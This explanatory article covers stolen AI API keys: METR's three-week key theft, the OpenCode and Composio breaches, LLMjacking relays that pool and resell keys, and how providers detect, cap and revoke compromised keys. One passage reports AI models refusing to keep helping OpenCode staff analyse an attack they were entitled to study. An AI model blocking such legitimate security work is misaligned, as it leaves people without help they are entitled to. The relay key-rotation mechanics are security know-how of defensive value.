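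Suppose an owner needs three hours to install a new key. If the provider only sends a warning, a thief can use the old key for those three hours. If the provider deactivates the key at once, the product is offline during that time. Deactivation is cheaper if the thief would spend more per hour than the owner would lose from an hour offline. The Reddit user's thief spent about $1,700 an hour, which is probably far more than a student project would lose but less than a busy online shop might lose.

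The provider usually knows neither figure. It also cannot tell whether a thief has copied the key yet. If nobody has, deactivation interrupts the product before any theft. But waiting for proof is risky, because anyone can search GitHub for keys, as Meli and colleagues did.

Owners soon notice when their product stops working, but many ignore warnings. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian looked for leaked private keys that belonged to website security certificates. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates were revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them. The iPhone developers who left their apps unfixed for three months had also received a warning.

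Waiting does not guarantee that the product stays online, either, because a thief may exhaust the account's quota or spending limit first.

Immediate deactivation is therefore the better default for a key that only gives access to an AI model. If the key also supports a map or another public service, the provider can remove only its access to the model, which stops the expensive misuse and keeps the honest customer's website working. A customer with a critical product might reasonably prefer a warning and a few hours to install a new key, with a low spending cap on the old one until then. The provider could let customers choose this in advance, since they know what an hour offline would cost them.

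## METR's stolen key: three weeks of misuse that looked like normal work

If a thief copies a key from a private server instead of public code, unusual traffic may be the only sign of the theft. In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, according to METR's 31 August security update (METR, 2026).

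### A key on a researcher's own server

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but a fault in the application, which an AI model had written, silently switched the login off. The server was open to anyone for several days, and an attacker took a key it held to METR's account for public models. METR suspects the attacker was searching newly registered websites for ones likely to hold such keys.

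The model's developer, which METR does not name, had given METR the credits for free. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* that the $600,000 is therefore the credits' commercial value, not money METR lost.

### Why nobody noticed

The misuse came to $600,000 over three weeks, or almost $29,000 a day. METR missed it partly because its own use is heavy and irregular. It often runs large evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens, the units of text by which providers measure use. Staff had also grown used to the many strange errors that come with working on unreleased models, including warnings about rate limits when use is not high.

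Not every user of METR's internal dashboard could see data on rate-limited requests, which a provider refuses because the account has exceeded its allowance. A thief using the same allowance as METR's researchers may also have caused more of these refusals, but many staff could not have seen the increase on the dashboard.

Finally, METR was not paying for the tokens, so no bill or budget limited the spending. At the time, it also could not set a spending cap on this kind of key.

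Theft is much easier to spot on a small customer's account. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a Mexican software company that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026 a thief ran up $82,314 on its account in roughly two days, probably the same theft that the Reddit user described. That is about 455 times the company's usual monthly bill, and nearly 7,000 times its usual daily spending. METR's thief spent less per day, and on an account where large, sudden increases were routine.

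METR eventually recognised that the increase in use was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. The provider could not have ruled out an evaluation from its logs alone, because they do not show which evaluations METR had planned.

### What METR switched off

METR revoked all of the researcher's access, shut down the server and replaced the credentials on it. It copied the server and the researcher's laptop for investigation, then wiped the laptop. It also alerted the AI company. METR and its security consultants, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key.

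The researcher lost all access despite not having stolen anything. METR does not report whether colleagues were using the same key or whether replacing it interrupted their work.

The damage stopped there because METR keeps its more sensitive keys separate. It sorts its data and credentials into four categories:

1. Published material.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and the keys to those models.
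3. Results and keys for more sensitive access, such as to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or reasoning that developers hide from ordinary customers.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as how a company trains its models.

The researcher had no access to the third or fourth category, so the thief got access only to models already on sale to the public. The theft also gave METR no reason to cut off colleagues who were evaluating unreleased models.

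This separation depends on people categorizing things correctly. In May, METR learned that a database meant for results from public models also contained some sensitive results, and that a bug could have exposed them. METR found no evidence that attackers had read them.

The same month, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The warning did not identify a stolen credential, so METR had no single key to revoke. It turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack.

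### Why most alarms would be wrong

A provider could look for stolen keys by flagging every key with unusual use. Suppose, for illustration, that it has issued 1,000,000 keys and that thieves are using 1,000 of them. Its detector flags 95% of the stolen keys and 1% of the honest ones.

The detector raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, or 10,940 in total. The chance that a flagged key is stolen is

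950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

If the provider disabled every flagged key, it would cut off more than ten uncompromised keys for each stolen one, and 50 stolen keys would still work. Disabling the stolen keys would also interrupt service for their honest owners.

Many people would guess a much higher figure than 8.7% because they overlook how rare theft is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to computer security, using the example of a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag at most about one innocent record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be correct.

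Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit these systems more than missed intrusions do. The same is true of the million API keys. If the detector caught all 1,000 stolen keys, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 48.7%.

Axelsson also expected people to start ignoring a system that is usually wrong. METR's staff had similarly grown used to spurious errors, and METR has since worked to eliminate "noise" alerts.

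Axelsson assumes brief attacks in the example but acknowledges that someone using a stolen identity may leave traces in many more records. A detector that examines three weeks of a key's use therefore has more evidence than one that examines a single request, but the extra evidence helps only if the thief uses the key differently from its owner.

### What a second signal adds

A second signal can make the alarms much more reliable if it is independent of the first. Suppose that 80% of stolen keys and 1% of honest ones are used from an unfamiliar network, and that this is no more common among heavily used honest keys than among other honest keys. If the provider acts only on keys with both signals, it will flag 760 stolen keys and about 100 honest ones, so 88% of the flagged keys will be stolen. But it will miss 240 stolen keys instead of 50.

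But real signals are often linked. A company that launches a product abroad will have both heavier use and requests from unfamiliar networks. If half of the honest keys with unusual use also have requests from an unfamiliar network, only 13% of the alarms will be right.

| Detector (illustrative figures) | Stolen keys flagged | Honest keys flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual use | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
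| Unusual use, catching every theft | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Unusual use, with a tenth of the false alarms | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Unusual use and an independent second signal | 760 | 100 | 88% |
| Unusual use and a second signal that often accompanies it | 760 | 4,995 | 13% |

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's systems to test how much combining signals improves attack detection. The simulation included honest activity that resembles an attack, such as product launches and nightly backups. Linking signals about the same people, devices and services raised the share of cross-system attacks detected from 62% to 81%, with the same limit of ten false alarms a day. These are best-case results, because every simulated system kept logs and the detector could match identities across them, whereas an AI provider sees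 its own logs but not the customer's.

The provider can get better evidence by asking the customer. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI provider alerted the software company Comet to unusual activity involving Opik, its platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. The alert led to the discovery that an intruder had taken 29 keys. The unusual activity justified contacting Comet, though it would have been a poor reason to disable a key without asking. Answering a question takes an honest customer a few minutes, so a provider can accept being wrong much more often when it asks than when it disables a key.

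### Why more logs may not help

In traitor tracing, the operator can repeat its test until the chance of accusing an innocent subscriber is as small as it likes. In Boneh and colleagues' scheme, the operator encrypts a fresh random message for each trial, so every trial adds new evidence about which keys the decoder contains. An AI provider does not gain evidence this way by continuing to watch the same ambiguous traffic.

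The difference shows up in the odds. Each new observation multiplies the odds of theft by

P(observation if the key is stolen) / P(observation if the key is honest)

In the example above, the odds that the key is stolen start at 1 to 999. The first alarm is 95 times as likely for a stolen key as for an honest one (95% against 1%), so the odds become 95 to 999, or the same 8.7%. Now suppose an honest customer set off the alarm on Monday by starting a two-week evaluation. The evaluation will almost certainly set it off again on Tuesday, but so would a thief who was still using the key, so Tuesday's alarm hardly changes the odds. If the alarms continue for two weeks, the provider will know precisely how heavily the key is being used but still won't know who is using it.

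The customer can run something closer to a tracer's test by stopping all its own programs for a few minutes. Any requests that still arrive under the key must come from a thief or from a program the customer forgot to stop. The test interrupts honest work, and only the customer can run it, because the provider doesn't know which programs are the customer's own.

### Limiting the loss without finding the thief

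Spending limits and alerts reduce the damage from a theft without anyone having to decide which requests come from honest users. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes hard limits as well as alerts, which notify the customer but let requests continue.

These controls are recent. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* were unsure whether the company's earlier budget settings would stop requests. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI introduced hard limits on 22 July 2026. Since 4 August, customers have also been able to break down usage and costs by API key, which makes it easier to find the key behind an increase.

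Google introduced monthly spending caps for individual Gemini projects on 16 March 2026. The caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and customers must pay for anything spent in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). At the rate of the Mexican theft, ten minutes would cost about $290. A $500 cap, nearly three times the company's normal monthly spending, would have kept its bill below about $800.

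A cap based on the customer's bill would not have stopped METR's thief, because the thief was using free credits. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, its caps usually count usage at list price, before subtracting credits, so they could also limit the theft of free credits.

Caps protect customers much less when their use is irregular. Suppose an organisation's honest spending ranges from $50,000 in a quiet month to $500,000 in a busy one. It needs a cap of at least $500,000 to avoid interrupting its own work, but in a quiet month a thief could spend $450,000 before reaching the cap.

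Providers' own limits have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for its three standard tiers and no cap for customers with custom arrangements. At the average rate of spending on METR's stolen key, a thief would take a week to reach the $200,000 cap.

Anthropic also sets "ramp limits", which allow a customer's use of a model in any minute to exceed the customer's recent peak only by a fixed step. This slows down a thief on a quiet account, but an organisation that has just finished a large evaluation has a high recent peak, so a thief with its key can use the model more heavily before reaching the limit. An honest customer whose product suddenly becomes popular may have requests refused. Anthropic advises customers to start large jobs slowly and spread their requests evenly.

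Reaching a monthly cap is more disruptive for honest users, because the service stays off until the next month or until somebody raises or lifts the cap. At Google, service can take up to an hour to return to normal after a customer lifts a cap, and the cap does not trigger again that month unless the customer sets a higher amount. A customer who mistakes a thief's spending for a busy week and lifts the cap may therefore have no cap for the rest of the month.

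Limits can also go wrong without any theft:

- In the April 2026 forum post *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a developer who had spent $227 reported that Google was still applying the limits of a tier with a $250 cap, although the account had qualified for a $2,000 cap. This blocked image generation in the developer's live product.
- In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), another customer reported more than eight days of refused requests across every project on the account. The customer had spent about $250 and should have had a $2,000 cap, so Google's servers were probably still enforcing the old one.

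An alert avoids these interruptions, but it works only if the person who receives it can tell whether the spending is legitimate. METR has added alerts to its keys where possible and now monitors the keys for unusual use. At an organisation like METR, alerts should go to somebody who knows which evaluations are running, early enough for that person to check the spending before a hard limit stops everyone's work.

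## The OpenCode breach: many teams' keys revoked at once

In October 2026 an intruder broke into OpenCode, a company that stored API keys for many teams. OpenCode could tell which customers' keys were at risk, so nobody had to judge from a key's traffic whether to revoke it. METR, by contrast, had trouble noticing its stolen key because the thief's requests looked like METR's own work. But revoking a key exposed in the OpenCode breach could cut off a whole team.

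OpenCode is an open-source AI programming tool. Its optional online service, OpenCode Console, lets a team share access to AI models, as The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains. The team saves its own OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which adds the key to each member's request and forwards the request to the provider. Members never see the key, so they can't paste it into public code or take it with them when they leave. The drawback is that Console holds many teams' keys in one place.

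### The break-in

On the night of 16 October, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The next morning, a Saturday, OpenCode emailed the affected customers and told them to revoke their keys with each provider and replace them. It later announced that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. Keys saved only in OpenCode's desktop and command-line programs were not at risk, because those programs store them on the user's computer.

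OpenCode has not said how many people 1.4% represents. Its chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers all of OpenCode, and Console may have far fewer (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*).

*OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) mentions customers who learned of the theft through usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode's email arrived. Victims then compared their cases online. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) reports that they had not posted their keys on GitHub or run suspicious programs, but had all stored a key in Console. These victims already knew whose keys the thief was using, unlike a television operator with a pirate decoder, but had to work out where the keys had leaked.

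One user reported losing $281 through an OpenAI key and $168 through an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed", not that anyone copied them. Somebody very probably did copy them, because several customers reported unauthorised use at about the same time.

### The dispute over "distillation"

OpenCode described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation here means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. OpenCode has not named the attackers or explained how the breach is related to distillation, and FintecDaily reports that engineers and security specialists objected to the description.

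A thief with many stolen keys could maintain the steady supply of answers that distillation needs, perhaps millions, by switching to another key when one fails. Some argued that the stolen keys were unsuitable for distillation because a stolen key often stops working after a few hundred dollars of use, when it reaches a limit or its owner notices. But a thousand keys that each lasted for $500 of use would supply $500,000 worth of answers. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had also said in September that the labs behind distillation campaigns reach its models partly through stolen API keys.

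The critics had a stronger point when they said that "distillation" describes what the thieves may have done with the keys, not how they got them. Whether the thieves used the keys to train a model or resold them, OpenCode had failed to protect its customers' credentials, and the customers had to revoke them.

### How the three providers responded

Anthropic revoked every Claude key it suspected had leaked, according to a statement by Anthropic's Lydia Hallie in 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026). The Chinese outlet published the statement by 10:17 a.m. Beijing time on 18 October, still the evening of 17 October in the United States. Anthropic therefore acted within about a day of the break-in, without waiting for each customer to read an email sent on a Saturday.

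One Google user reported about €200 of unauthorised use, after which Google suspended the project for excessive abuse. FintecDaily describes a similar case in which a thief spent more than $1,000 in a few hours and Google's automatic fraud controls shut down the customer's whole production project. FintecDaily isn't reliable on every detail (it says the thieves used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was long out of date), but the two reports are consistent.

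Google's system correctly detected abuse in these cases, but suspending the project punished the victim and could also have stopped services that had never used the stolen key. Anthropic acted more narrowly, revoking only the keys at risk and leaving a customer's other keys working.

OpenAI's alerts warned some customers early. OpenAI was also the first of the three to give victims hope of a refund, according to FintecDaily.

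During the investigation, AI models at first helped OpenCode's staff analyse the attack, then refused to continue. The staff were entitled to study the attack, but the models' safeguards reacted to the content of their requests, which looked like hacking. The problem eased after OpenAI gave the team access to Daybreak Blue, one of its cybersecurity offerings.

### Why deleting the key from Console did not help

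Deleting a key from Console removed only the copy stored there. The provider's records still listed the key as valid, so the thief, who had another copy, could send requests directly to the provider. 新智元 warned its readers that changing a password did not revoke the key either.

For the same reason, a spending limit set in Console did not protect a team. Console counts only the requests that pass through its own servers, so a team with a $100 budget there could still receive a $1,700 bill from the provider.

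Only the customer or the provider could stop the thief, because OpenCode held keys for using the models but not the administrator credentials needed to revoke them.

### Revoking keys from a list

OpenCode knew which workspaces the breach affected, so it could in principle give each provider a list of the exposed keys. It said it was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but has not said publicly that it sent them lists. Anthropic probably received one, since it would otherwise have struggled to identify "all" the suspected keys. Anthropic could have searched its logs for keys used from Console's servers, but that would also have caught keys belonging to unaffected Console customers.

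A list lets a provider revoke keys before anyone misuses them. Consider again a provider with 1,000,000 keys and a detector that flags 95% of the keys thieves are using and 1% of the rest. This time, a breach has exposed 5,000 keys, and thieves have started using 500 of them.

| | Exposed keys revoked | Exposed keys still working | Unexposed keys revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke every key the detector flags | 520 | 4,480 | 9,950 |
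| Revoke every key on a complete, accurate list | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The detector misses most of the exposed keys because thieves have not used them yet, and all the traffic on them comes from honest users. A more sensitive detector would miss them too. The security company Safeguard, whose advice Poireault summarises, therefore told OpenCode's customers not to assume a key was safe just because its usage looked normal.

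A stranger may have a copy of a listed key, just as with a key posted on GitHub. That is the reason to revoke it, even if the owner's requests look ordinary.

If the breached company sends the provider a list of working keys, someone could steal the list. The company can instead send a fingerprint of each key, calculated with a one-way function. The provider can find the matches by calculating fingerprints of the keys it has issued in the same way, but a thief who intercepts the list cannot turn the fingerprints back into keys.

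The list's accuracy depends on how much the company knows about the break-in. OpenCode has not said when the intruder first got in or how many keys the old system held. A key that a customer had deleted from Console months earlier might still have been in that system. Safeguard advised customers to check every key they had ever stored in Console, including those added by other administrators, even if they had not received OpenCode's email.

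### One key for the whole team

If 20 programmers on a team share one Anthropic key, revoking it in Console means that none of them can use Claude with it any longer. Owners of the WinDVD disc player, who also shared keys, had a similar problem.

Restoring the team's access can be easy if it used the key only in Console, because the key is then stored in one place. An administrator creates a new key and saves it there once, and nobody has to change anything on the 20 programmers' computers.

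Replacing the key is much harder if the team also used it elsewhere. Safeguard's list of places to check includes automated build systems, configuration files, live applications and team members' machines. If a team had saved its live product's key in Console, the product would stop working when the provider revoked the key, even if the product never used Console. Safeguard recommends a separate, restricted key for Console, which would have limited the interruption to people using Console.

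A team that immediately saved a new key in Console also risked having it stolen in another breach. Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's founders, wrote on 18 October that attackers had been trying to get into its systems for 48 hours. Where possible, team members could use keys stored on their own computers until OpenCode had secured the service.

### Replacing a key that a thief is using

The usual way to replace a key is to create a new one, move every program to it, and only then revoke the old one. Normally, the owner can tell that every program has moved when the old key's usage falls to zero. If a thief is also using the old key, its usage may never reach zero, and the owner cannot easily tell the thief's requests from those of a forgotten program. An owner who waits for the usage to stop would let the thief decide when the key is revoked.

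The thief may also spend money faster than the owner can update the programs. *Ignored for 3 weeks*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a different theft in which an attacker flooded the account with requests within 34 minutes. The customer had set a monthly limit of $600 but ended up with a fraudulent balance of $1,893. The alerts for 50% and 100% of the limit arrived at the same time. The theft apparently happened before OpenAI introduced its current hard limits in July 2026, so the customer's limit may not have been able to stop requests.

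If the attacker spent the full $1,893 in those 34 minutes, the rate was about $56 a minute. At that rate, taking two hours to replace the key would have cost about $6,700. FintecDaily says the $1,700 loss in the OpenCode breach occurred in a single day. At that slower rate, two hours would have cost about $140. Some owners might accept that loss to keep a product online, but a thief who starts slowly can speed up at any time.

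As a compromise, a team can create the new key first, revoke the old one immediately, and then update its programs, starting with the most important. Creating a key is usually quick and interrupts nothing.

| Order of replacement | How long the thief can use the old key | How long honest programs are offline |
|---|---|---|
| Update every program, then revoke | Until the owner has updated the last program | Not at all, unless the thief exhausts a limit |
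| Create a new key, revoke the old one, then update | Only while the owner creates the new key | Until each program has the new key |
| Provider revokes before the owner acts | Until the provider acts | Until the owner notices, creates a new key and installs it |

Any Anthropic customers who had not replaced their keys before the company revoked them were in the last position. The delay was probably longest for teams whose administrator was away for the weekend.

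Even a quick replacement may not restore service. *API Access Blocked Due to Disputed Unauthorized Usage*, another forum post unrelated to OpenCode, describes a customer who reports revoking a stolen OpenAI key at once and asking the company to review the charges. During the review, the disputed charges kept the account over its quota, and the customer's live product could not use the API. A new key does not help when the block applies to the whole account, so the provider would also need to set the disputed charges aside, at least temporarily.

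### Composio: revoking more when the list is uncertain

Composio, which connects AI agents to services such as GitHub and Gmail, had a similar breach on 21 May 2026. It knew less about what the attacker had taken, so it revoked far more credentials. According to Composio's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker obtained credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 connections to other services, or roughly 0.3% of active connections. Composio revoked these and, as a precaution, the GitHub tokens of all its users.

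Composio then found that the attacker had probably reached a temporary store containing 5,241 of its customers' Composio API keys. It revoked those keys and acknowledged that this might have taken customers' live products offline.

Composio still did not know whether other keys had leaked, so it required every customer of its developer platform to replace their keys by 11 p.m. on Saturday, 23 May. It had published its first advisory about leaked API keys at 5 a.m. that day, so customers had at most 18 hours. After the deadline, it deleted all keys created before 11 p.m. on 22 May. Customers who acted in time could install a new key before losing the old one, but a thief could also use any other stolen keys until the deadline.

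Composio also restricted existing keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach. This could block a thief without cutting off the customer, but it blocked honest users whose address had changed or who had connected through a private network service. They got an error even though their key was valid, and had to add the new address or create another key.

Composio could revoke many of the outside credentials itself, which OpenCode could not do with its customers' model keys. Services such as GitHub and Google let a connected application cancel the access tokens that users have granted it. Most ordinary API keys could not be canceled this way, so Composio told customers to replace them at the service that had issued them, not just delete them.

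Composio also alerted more than 50 outside providers, including OpenAI, so that they could revoke exposed keys whose owners it could not contact directly. It warned that some providers might contact users before revoking keys.

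## Jet Night and the relays: stolen keys pooled and resold

A thief with more keys than they can use may sell them to a relay, which pools them and charges customers for access to the models. If the provider revokes one of these keys, the key's owner may lose all access to the models, but the relay loses only a small part of its supply.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, covers attacks that Mandiant, the company's incident-response business, handled during the year. "LLMjacking" means using someone else's access to a language model and leaving them with the bill. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google has started to see criminals specialise. Some break in and steal access, while others resell it through relays that Google calls "LLM Mixers".

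### Unlimited access for $60 a month

One of these relays, Jet Night, advertised an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that a legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250. In one incident, an attacker used stolen access to make more than 500,000 requests for Jet Night in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

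The bill probably covers more than those eight hours, since otherwise each request would have cost about $2. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that relays can make tens of millions of requests a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges. That is less than ten cents a request. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Google's figures of more than $100,000 for a single day and $1 million for the cumulative charges at some organisations.

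According to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), Google believes that Jet Night runs on stolen keys and could not make a profit without them. The victim's bill is the better evidence for this, since Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to collect $1 million. The low price alone doesn't prove it, because any flat-rate plan makes money on customers who rarely use it.

Jet Night has posted outage notices on its Telegram channel. Heaton (2026) reports in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* that Google attributes the outages to victims noticing the theft and revoking their keys. If so, revocation interrupts the relay, at least for a while. Google does not give the number of victims, so outsiders cannot tell how many honest teams lost access at the same time.

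*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases, attackers broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI models that the company had never used. The company could switch the models off again without interrupting any honest use, but it would still have to replace the stolen cloud credential, which might interrupt other programs.

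### How a relay restocks

Relays need a steady supply of keys because owners keep revoking them. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine companies that serve AI developers, including OpenCode, disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Public reports of these incidents describe intruders searching for stored credentials, especially those that give access to AI models.

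Read and McCarthy followed one key that an intruder had stolen in such a breach. Somebody tested it within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next four days it was used for no more than 120 unauthorised requests a day, apparently by a program checking that it still worked. Then it was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before somebody dealt with it.

Unit 42 has seen thieves add exposed credentials to a relay within minutes, but other keys are exploited much later. Heaton describes an experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook University left working keys inside 300 decoy software packages. For weeks nobody spent the balance on the OpenAI keys, and then someone used it up in under 24 hours. The researchers think thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer used them.

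Criminals can also use stolen keys to run the AI agents that search for more. Amazon set up decoy servers and watched criminals' agents steal keys and use them to run the agents' own underlying models, according to Heaton. The agents gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because its owner had probably revoked it or other thieves had used it up.

### Why revoking one key barely hurts

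A relay's software keeps a list of keys and chooses one for each request. If the provider rejects that key, the software can remove it from the list and resend the request with another. The customer logs in to the relay with a separate credential that stays the same, so they may notice only a short delay.

If 1,000 keys share the work equally, revoking one removes only 0.1% of the relay's capacity.

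How long the pool lasts depends on how quickly the relay replaces its keys. Suppose it starts with K keys and needs at least M to serve its customers. Each day, owners and providers revoke r keys and the relay adds a new ones. If r is larger than a, the pool falls to its minimum after

T = (K − M) / (r − a)

days. With 1,000 keys, a minimum of 200, 50 revocations a day and 30 replacements, this takes 800/20, or 40 days.

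| Keys revoked each day | Keys added each day | Time for the pool to fall from 1,000 keys to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 16 days |
| 50 | 30 | 40 days |
| 100 | 30 | About 11 days |
| 50 | 50 | Never |

A single large theft can undo weeks of this work. If the relay that loses 50 keys a day and adds 30 also buys 500 keys from another breach, it can keep running for another 25 days.

The formula assumes that owners and providers find the same number of keys each day even as the pool shrinks. It may be more realistic to assume that each key lasts a certain number of days on average. Whatever its original size, the pool then settles at that average multiplied by the number of keys added each day.

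For a relay that adds 30 keys a day, the results are very different depending on how long the keys survive:

- If they last three weeks, as METR's stolen key did, the pool settles at 630 keys.
- If they last five and a quarter days, like the key that Read and McCarthy followed, it settles at about 160, which is too few for a relay that needs 200.
- If they last one day, it settles at 30.

Halving the time it takes to revoke stolen keys therefore halves the pool, and the relay can restore it only by acquiring keys twice as fast.

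Some keys, however, are much more valuable than others. The account billed nearly $1 million gave Jet Night about as much model use as 2,000 keys that each stopped working after $500. A relay that depends on one such account may run short as soon as the owner revokes the key, which could explain some of Jet Night's outages.

Revoking a key also achieves little if the thief can create another. Unit 42 warns that someone with a stolen administrator account can issue new keys and remove billing limits. The owner has to lock the thief out of that account as well, or the thief will add the new keys to the pool.

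### Pools without stolen keys

Other relays and similar programs pool accounts that offer free access. Hou and colleagues studied 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI models and traced 1,588 paths by which a request could reach a model. On 304 of these paths (19.1%), the software could choose or rotate among accounts. If each account came with 50 free requests a day, someone with ten accounts could make 500.

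These figures describe what the software can do, so they do not measure how many people run it with several accounts. They also cover only free access, so they cannot be used to estimate how many relays sell access through stolen API keys.

The free access may come from a business unconnected to the project. Hou and colleagues cite Chipotlai Max, which uses the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to write code. If the model's provider revoked the key behind such a chatbot, customers asking about their orders would lose the service too. It would be better for the business to make the chatbot refuse requests for code.

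In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many could have passed for ordinary customers' accounts.

Anthropic found that one relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic to make them harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A pool of stolen keys presents the provider with the same difficulty, but banning a fraudulent account, unlike revoking a stolen key, doesn't cut off a victim, as long as the provider has correctly identified the account as fraudulent.

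| What the pool contains | Who bears the cost | Honest users outside the relay who may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys | The keys' owners | The owners' staff, programs and customers |
| Access to a company's chatbot | The company | People using the chatbot as intended |
| Free or fraudulent accounts | The provider, or the relay if it pays for them | None, if the provider has identified the accounts correctly |

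### Buying access to find the keys

An investigator can look for a relay's keys by becoming a customer. This is the closest counterpart to black-box tracing of a sealed decoder, except that the investigator needs the provider's help. The test works as follows:

1. The investigator buys access from the relay and sends a harmless request that contains a unique string, such as 32 random hexadecimal digits.
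2. The relay forwards the request to the provider under one of its keys.
3. The provider searches its logs for the string and finds which key delivered it.
4. The investigator sends more requests, each with a new string, to find other keys in the pool.

A match is practically never a coincidence. There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings of this length, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if 10 billion other requests each contained a random such string, the chance that any of them matched would be about 3 in 10²⁹. So one request is enough to identify one key, without the repeated trials that traitor tracing needs.

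Finding most of a pool takes more requests, but not an impractical number. If the relay chooses at random among N keys, m test requests will reveal on average

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵐ)

different keys. For a pool of 1,000 keys, 1,000 requests should reveal about 632 of them and 3,000 requests about 950. At one request a second, 3,000 requests take 50 minutes. Finding every last key would take about 7,500 requests on average. If the relay keeps each customer on the same key, the investigator will need many subscriptions instead.

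The provider would probably do best to collect stolen keys for an hour or so and revoke them together, since revoking them one at a time gives the relay more time to find replacements. But a victim losing $100,000 a day would lose about $4,200 more in that hour, so the provider might immediately revoke the keys running up the largest charges.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the buying half of this test for a different purpose in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They bought access from 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared the answers and charges with those of the official services. They had no access to the providers' logs, so they could not see which keys the relays used or what the relays forwarded.

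Their study shows several ways a test purchase could fail. A relay may answer from a stored copy of an earlier response, or send the request to a different model from the one the customer chose. In either case the string may never reach the provider looking for it, so its absence does not clear the relay. Relays may also alter requests. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether those relays had added text or inflated the count. The provider should therefore search for the string itself, not an exact copy of the whole request.

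A match proves that the relay, or a supplier behind it, can send requests under the key. Usually this means one of them holds the key. But a relay could instead send its requests through a company's unprotected server, like those behind some of the iPhone apps that Gao, Wang and colleagues tested. The string would then arrive under the company's key even though the relay had never seen the key.

A match does not show whether the key's owner is a theft victim who knows nothing about the relay, a partner selling it spare capacity, or the relay's operator under another name. If the key also carries ordinary use, theft is more likely, but a partner or operator could run honest programs on it too.

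The provider can revoke the key in all of these cases, but what it should do next depends on whether the owner is a victim or the relay's partner. A victim needs a new key and perhaps a refund, while a partner would pass the new key to the relay. The provider can learn more by giving the owner a new key and repeating the test purchase. If the new key also appears at the relay, either the owner is supplying it or the thief still has access to the owner's systems, so suspending the whole organization could still punish a victim.

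It is unclear whether providers make test purchases of this kind. Duggan's summary of Google's report does not mention any, and Unit 42 describes working in the opposite direction, starting from malicious requests in its cases and tracing them to domains that ran relay software. A provider that does make test purchases has good reason not to say so, because relays would start looking for the test requests.

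### Lawful services that look similar

Some companies openly sell access to many providers' models. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers a single interface and routes each request to a provider. A service like this can send thousands of people's requests through a few keys, so its traffic may look much like that of a relay using stolen keys.

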